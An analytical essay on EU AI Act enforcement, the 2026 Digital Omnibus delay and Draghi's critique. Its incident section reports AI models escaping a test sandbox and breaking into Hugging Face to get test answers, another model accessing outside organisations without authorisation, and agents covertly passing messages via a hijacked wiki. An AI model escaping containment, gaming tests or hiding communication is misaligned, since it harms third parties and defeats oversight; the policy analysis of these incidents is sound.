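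In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests about two security incidents that summer. One was the Hugging Face breach, and in the other an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

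By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, as Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have announced an evaluation of a model, an order to a provider or a fine. Four months is too short to call that a failure, but the Commission's stronger enforcement powers are still untested.

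### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and put the models in an environment without internet access. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

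Gao reports that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* both state that OpenAI did notify the AI Office. Benifei could still be right if the blog post came first. Either way, the Office heard about the breach from the company that caused it.

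It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the breach. According to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), the New York Times wrote in September that it was unclear whether the Act covered the breach, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. But Stan had written in August that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

Article 2(8) of the Act supports The New York Times on the general rule. It exempts research, testing and development until a company places the model on the market or puts it into service. Küsters concludes from this in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty.

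That conclusion fits the unreleased model, which OpenAI says was chiefly responsible for the breach, better than it fits GPT-5.6 Sol. Digital SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that Sol was a released product, available in Europe, and that its provider had a duty to secure it and report serious incidents. If OpenAI ran the test after releasing Sol, an exemption for work before release can hardly cover Sol's part in the breach. Bastians and Herbosch also consider the incident reportable, but warn that future ones may not be. A company that ran the same test using only unreleased models would have a much stronger claim to the exemption.

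Other provisions partly close this gap. Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had planned a closed test. Article 55 requires providers to consider risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, and the Code calls for signatories to manage risk throughout a model's life. The AI Office therefore has grounds to ask how a company tested a model that it later sold. It largely lacks those grounds if the company never sells the model, because the Code is a way of complying with the Act and can't extend it. The New York Times account describes the rule correctly but oversimplifies this breach, which also involved a model on sale.

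The exemption makes sense in product-safety law, on which the Commission modelled the Act. A prototype lift rarely endangers anyone outside the factory, so the rules don't need to apply until the manufacturer sells it. But an unreleased AI model can do damage from inside its developer's data centre. Arnold and Llerena expect that companies' internal models will usually be more capable than their public ones and may run with fewer safeguards. If so, the Act's strictest duties for models start after one of the riskiest periods.

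It is also unclear how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report about events in May, when its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. The independent researchers who revealed the incident said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and described the agents' tasks as harmless.

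OpenAI agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to each other. Euractiv says OpenAI didn't report this either, while The Next Web says the Commission confirmed receiving a report but wouldn't say when it arrived. Nobody has shown that the wiki incident caused measurable harm, so neither of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. Outside researchers discovered this incident too, and a duty to report can't help much if the company doesn't notice what its models are doing.

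Küsters wants the Commission to clarify, through the Code or official guidance, how providers should report serious incidents that occur in tests before release. He notes that aviation accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft. GovAI adds that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation of an incident. New wording in the Code could cover signatories that agreed to it. But guidance can't override Article 2(8), so a binding duty for models that companies never sell would probably require amending the Act.

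### Who checks the providers' claims?

Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said in the autumn that the Commission's working methods don't suit such a fast-changing technology. According to Uuk's summary, he added that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Benifei also wants the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Both think the EU enforces the rules too weakly, unlike Meta, which objects that the Code requires too much.

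Staffing is part of the problem. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* counted 36 people in the unit responsible in August, and The New York Times later reported about 40 in the Office's AI safety unit. That is not many people to read every large developer's safety reports, let alone test the models independently.

In November, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results. They also ask the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines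 and removal from the market.

The compute threshold shows why verification matters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts the model in the upper tier. If its developer reported only 12 trillion tokens, the total would be about 0.72 × 10²⁵, below the 10²⁵ threshold. The AI Office would need records of the training run to detect the discrepancy.

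Test results are harder still to check, because companies have a say in what the tests mean. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, points out that providers decide for themselves what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these choices. Companies would have to disclose them but could still make them as they liked. Hungary has suggested going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

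Virkkunen gave the Commission's general answer to its critics in October, before the open letter. She said the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules" and the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps to make companies follow them. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the Office has done nothing, but a weaker one to the demand for verification, since a request for information mostly produces more statements from the companies. The Office could check those statements by using its power to evaluate models.

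## Why was the Act delayed, and what does the delay show?

The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems mainly because the technical standards were late and member states had not finished setting up the authorities to enforce them. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for uses such as hiring and credit were due to apply. Mario Draghi had made the best-known call for a pause ten months earlier, for different reasons.

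### Draghi's complaints

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked Draghi in 2023 to report on how the EU could stay competitive. His report, *The future of European competitiveness*, came out on 9 September 2024. It counts around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Draghi objects that many EU laws dictate business practices in advance to avert possible risks. One of his examples is the AI Act's compute threshold for general-purpose models, which he says "some state-of-the-art models already exceed".

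According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, Draghi praises the aims of the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but he also warns that their complexity and possible inconsistencies could hold back European AI. For EU law in general, he cites an analysis by the lobby group BusinessEurope, which found 169 duplicate requirements in 13 laws, with outright inconsistencies in 11 per cent of them. Draghi thinks that large companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply, while young ones may decide not to operate in the EU at all.

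Those complaints are about burden. Draghi also complains that EU lawmaking as a whole is slow, taking an average of 19 months from the Commission's proposal to the signing of the law. The AI Act took almost 38 months, but his average covers only the first half of the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, when the Act was still under negotiation. Clifford Chance's *How long is the EU legislative process* (2025) gives an average of 25 months, counting up to publication, for financial services laws under the 2019–2024 Commission. The AI Act was slower than that average too, but by a smaller margin.

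Reducing the burden of regulation can conflict with making laws faster. To reduce burden, Draghi wants the Commission to spend at least six months at the start of each term testing existing laws, and wants Parliament and the Council to measure the cost of their own amendments. These steps might have improved the rules for general-purpose AI, which negotiators wrote without an impact assessment, but they would probably have delayed the Act further. To speed up lawmaking, he wants the Council to make more decisions by qualified majority instead of unanimity. This wouldn't have sped up the AI Act, because the Council already decided on it by qualified majority.

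On 16 September 2025, at a conference marking his report's first anniversary, Draghi called for a pause in the next phase of the Act, which covers high-risk systems. He wanted the EU to understand the drawbacks better first, according to The Brussels Times' *EU falls behind on growth a year after Draghi report*. His objection that the rules were coming too early is compatible with his complaint about slow lawmaking, since a legislature can take years to agree on a law and still apply it before anyone is ready. But slow lawmaking is not a reason for a pause, which delays the law's protections further.

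Draghi's example of the compute threshold is weak. The upper tier exists for the most advanced models, so a threshold that none of them crossed would have been useless. When his report appeared, the Act had been in force for 39 days and none of its duties applied yet, so his warning about its effects was a forecast. He also gives many other reasons why Europe lags in AI, including a fragmented market and weaker demand for venture capital. He notes that American companies receive 61 per cent of global funding for AI start-ups and EU companies 6 per cent.

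The forecast could still prove right. Draghi's better evidence comes from the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. He said at the conference that it has raised data costs for EU businesses by about 20 per cent compared with American ones. But his reason for the pause has a problem, because a rule that nobody has to follow yet produces little evidence about its drawbacks. Limited trials could produce some, and his report recommends more use of clauses that allow them.

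### From the proposal to the new dates

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. It wanted the high-risk rules to start once standards and other support were available, but no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Armangau (2025) reported in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that experts and members of Parliament regretted the retreat from rules adopted only a year before. Parliament and the Council dropped the condition that support be available first and made the two dates fixed.

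Under the Commission's plan, the rules could have started early if the standards were ready, but would have applied from set final dates even without them. Companies therefore couldn't have planned for an exact start date. The Commission also decides when to list a standard, so it would have gained a large say in when a law passed by Parliament took effect. Fixed dates avoid both problems, but like the Commission's final dates, they rely on the standards being ready in time, which they weren't in 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls on the Commission to have the supporting measures ready "in due time". If they aren't, companies will again face rules without the means to follow them, or lawmakers will have to postpone the rules a second time.

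The Commission's package also covered the GDPR and other digital laws. Lawmakers split off the AI part and fast-tracked it to beat the August deadline, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rest was still under negotiation when the Omnibus entered into force, so the overlap between the GDPR and the AI Act that worried Draghi largely remains.

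Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. It reached a political agreement with the Council on 7 May, according to thesolai's *EU AI Act Omnibus reprieve comes with new teeth* (2026). Parliament approved the final text on 16 June, which is why some accounts give June as the date of adoption, and the Council followed on 29 June. The law is officially dated 8 July, the day it was signed, according to the EU legal database's entry for European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Official Journal published it on 24 July. The process took less than eight months from proposal to signature, well under half of Draghi's average.

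| Rules | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
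| A national "sandbox" in each member state, where companies test AI under supervision | August 2026 | August 2027 | 12 months |
| Most other transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | None |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | None |
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | None |

For some products the delay will last longer than the table shows, because the Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A firm that begins selling a tool for ranking job applicants in November 2027, for example, can keep selling it after 2 December without meeting the high-risk duties. Under the old date, it would have had to launch the tool before August 2026 to get that exemption. Many software firms update their products too often to benefit for long, and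 systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

### Who was not ready?

Parliament and the Council give two main reasons for the delay. Standards, common specifications and guidance were late, and member states were late in setting up the national authorities. The debate has mostly been about the standards, which the policy analyst Laura Caroli considers a mistake. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, she points out that standards are voluntary, whereas the law can't work without authorities to enforce it, so she considers the member states' delays "an even more substantial factor".

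Caroli is right about the law, though she may underestimate how much companies depend on standards in practice. Her point also shifts some responsibility for the delay to national governments and the Commission. Lawmakers did not control the standards committee, but national governments were supposed to set up their own authorities, and their ministers then voted in the Council to postpone the rules. The lack of common specifications was partly the Commission's choice. Some of the delay therefore came from ordinary administrative failure, which would have caused trouble even if AI had not advanced.

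### A new ban in the same law

Parliament and the Council used the Omnibus to add two bans to the Act. One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, videos or audio of an identifiable person without the person's explicit consent, including "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs. The other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

A company may not sell a system intended for either purpose, or a general image generator that lacks adequate safeguards if such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce. Safeguards could include training the system to refuse these requests, filtering its output and blocking the workarounds that people report. An organisation that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it sets out to make such material. The Act's duties for users don't cover private individuals acting for personal purposes, but national criminal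 law may.

Public alarm peaked in early January 2026, when users of the social network X were getting its chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs. The Omnibus became law about six months later, and the bans began to apply on 2 December, eleven months after the peak. Counting from January understates the delay, because nudification apps existed well before then. The Act's original list of prohibitions, adopted in June 2024, didn't mention them, and lawmakers took more than 29 months to close that gap.

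Six months is still quick for any legislature. The ban deals with a narrow problem, few people would defend the apps in public, and companies don't have to wait for a harmonised standard. Legislators were also already negotiating a bill that had to pass before August. They won't have all of these advantages with most future AI problems.

### Was the delay a surrender to industry?

Reuters reported the November proposal under a headline that described it as coming "after Big Tech pushback" (Mukherjee and Meijer, 2025). In *European AI FOMO*, Bieker and Nolan (2026) see a wider change at the Commission, from setting rules for the world to a fear of missing out on AI. CEPS had used the same phrase in 2023 to criticise the opposite fault, accusing lawmakers of adding rules to avoid missing the latest technology.

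Industry lobbied for relief and got some. The Omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component, for instance, so an AI system that only makes a machine more efficient doesn't count as high-risk if its failure would endanger nobody. It also softens the duty to train staff in using AI. But the largest AI developers gained less than the delay suggests. Their duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and the Omnibus gave the AI Office more power over the products they build on those models. The delay mostly helps firms that make or use software for tasks such as recruitment and lending. Much of the harm falls on job applicants and borrowers, who have to wait another 16 months for the Act's protections.

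Lawmakers had a good case for postponing the rules in some form. Without a delay, companies in August 2026 would have had no listed standard and, in some countries, no working authority. Companies with the most lawyers would have coped best, which was already Draghi's worry about EU regulation.

### Did lawmakers use the chance to repair the Act?

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes to the Act mostly did not fix its difficulties, which she attributes to its design. Standards that have to work in healthcare, law enforcement and education alike may be of little use in any of them. Some products also need an assessment under several laws at once, and few assessment bodies are qualified to do it. A company that couldn't comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it when the new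 deadline arrives. She makes an exception for the nudification ban, which she says "closes a real gap" and shows that the EU can still legislate on substance.

One part of her argument has weakened since she wrote on 1 September 2026. In October, the Commission listed the standard on quality management, and CEN and CENELEC want to finish the other key standards by the end of the year. If they succeed, companies could have most of 2027 to prepare, although the Commission must still assess each standard before listing it.

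Raposo's verdict that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" is also a little harsh. Machinery makers will follow requirements in their own sector's law instead of the full high-risk rules. Assessment bodies can apply once for approval under both the AI Act and the relevant product law. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where other product laws already give equal protection, so that it can limit the matching duties in the AI Act. That could remove some of the duplication Draghi complained about.

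However, this last fix depends on delegated acts that the Commission still has to write. White & Case conclude that the extra time "does not materially reduce the work required". Jean-Monnet-Saar, a European law site, objects that the amendments are piecemeal and hard to understand, even for scholars who have studied the field for years. Raposo is right that lawmakers mostly gained time. Whether they wasted it depends on what the Commission, the standards bodies and the national governments finish before December 2027.

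### Can the Act adapt without a new law?

The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel answered Draghi in *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, published in The Regulatory Review. He agrees there is reason to worry, but thinks a pause only exposes the flaws of a law that can't adapt. ChatGPT has already upset the Act's design once, and he expects technology to do so again. He considers the Act's means of revision too weak, because they amount to yearly reviews and delegated acts that are "slow and often politicized", with the Commission as gatekeeper.

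The Act has three main provisions for keeping itself up to date:

- Article 7 lets the Commission add, change or remove high-risk uses, though it can add them only within the areas the Act already names.
- Article 51(3) lets it change the compute threshold for general-purpose models.
- Article 112 requires it to review the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year.

The Commission makes changes under Articles 7 and 51(3) by delegated act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make these changes. A review under Article 112 does not by itself change the Act.

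None of these provisions could have produced the two main corrections of 2026, because the Commission can't amend the starting dates in Article 113 or the bans in Article 5 by delegated act. Schrepel's criticism therefore holds for the problems that arose. But new legislation fixed them in under eight months, while the objection period for a delegated act can last up to six months, after the Commission has already consulted and drafted it. Much of that delay comes from giving elected bodies a veto.

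As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have used its powers to amend the list of high-risk uses (Article 7) or the compute threshold (Article 51(3)). Leaving the list alone matters little, since a new entry would have no effect before December 2027. Leaving the threshold unchanged is harder to excuse, because capable models such as DeepSeek-V3 fall below it.

Schrepel proposes building monitoring into the law. Companies would report data in machine-readable form, and lawmakers would have to revise the rules once, for example, the number of incidents or small firms' compliance costs passed a set level. This would make a failing rule harder to ignore. The system would work poorly for rules that don't apply yet, because companies would have no compliance costs to report. Incident counts also depend on companies noticing and disclosing what went wrong. Even after a revision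 was triggered, Parliament and the Council would still have to negotiate the new rule.

The Commission's original plan for the Omnibus included a little of what Schrepel has in mind. When the rules started to apply would have depended on when standards and other support became available, up to a set of final dates. If the standards weren't ready by then, lawmakers would still have had to pass another amendment to postpone the rules. Parliament and the Council rejected this plan and set fixed dates, citing legal certainty as one reason. Companies want both rules that adapt to events and years of notice about what the rules will be, but a law can't fully provide both.
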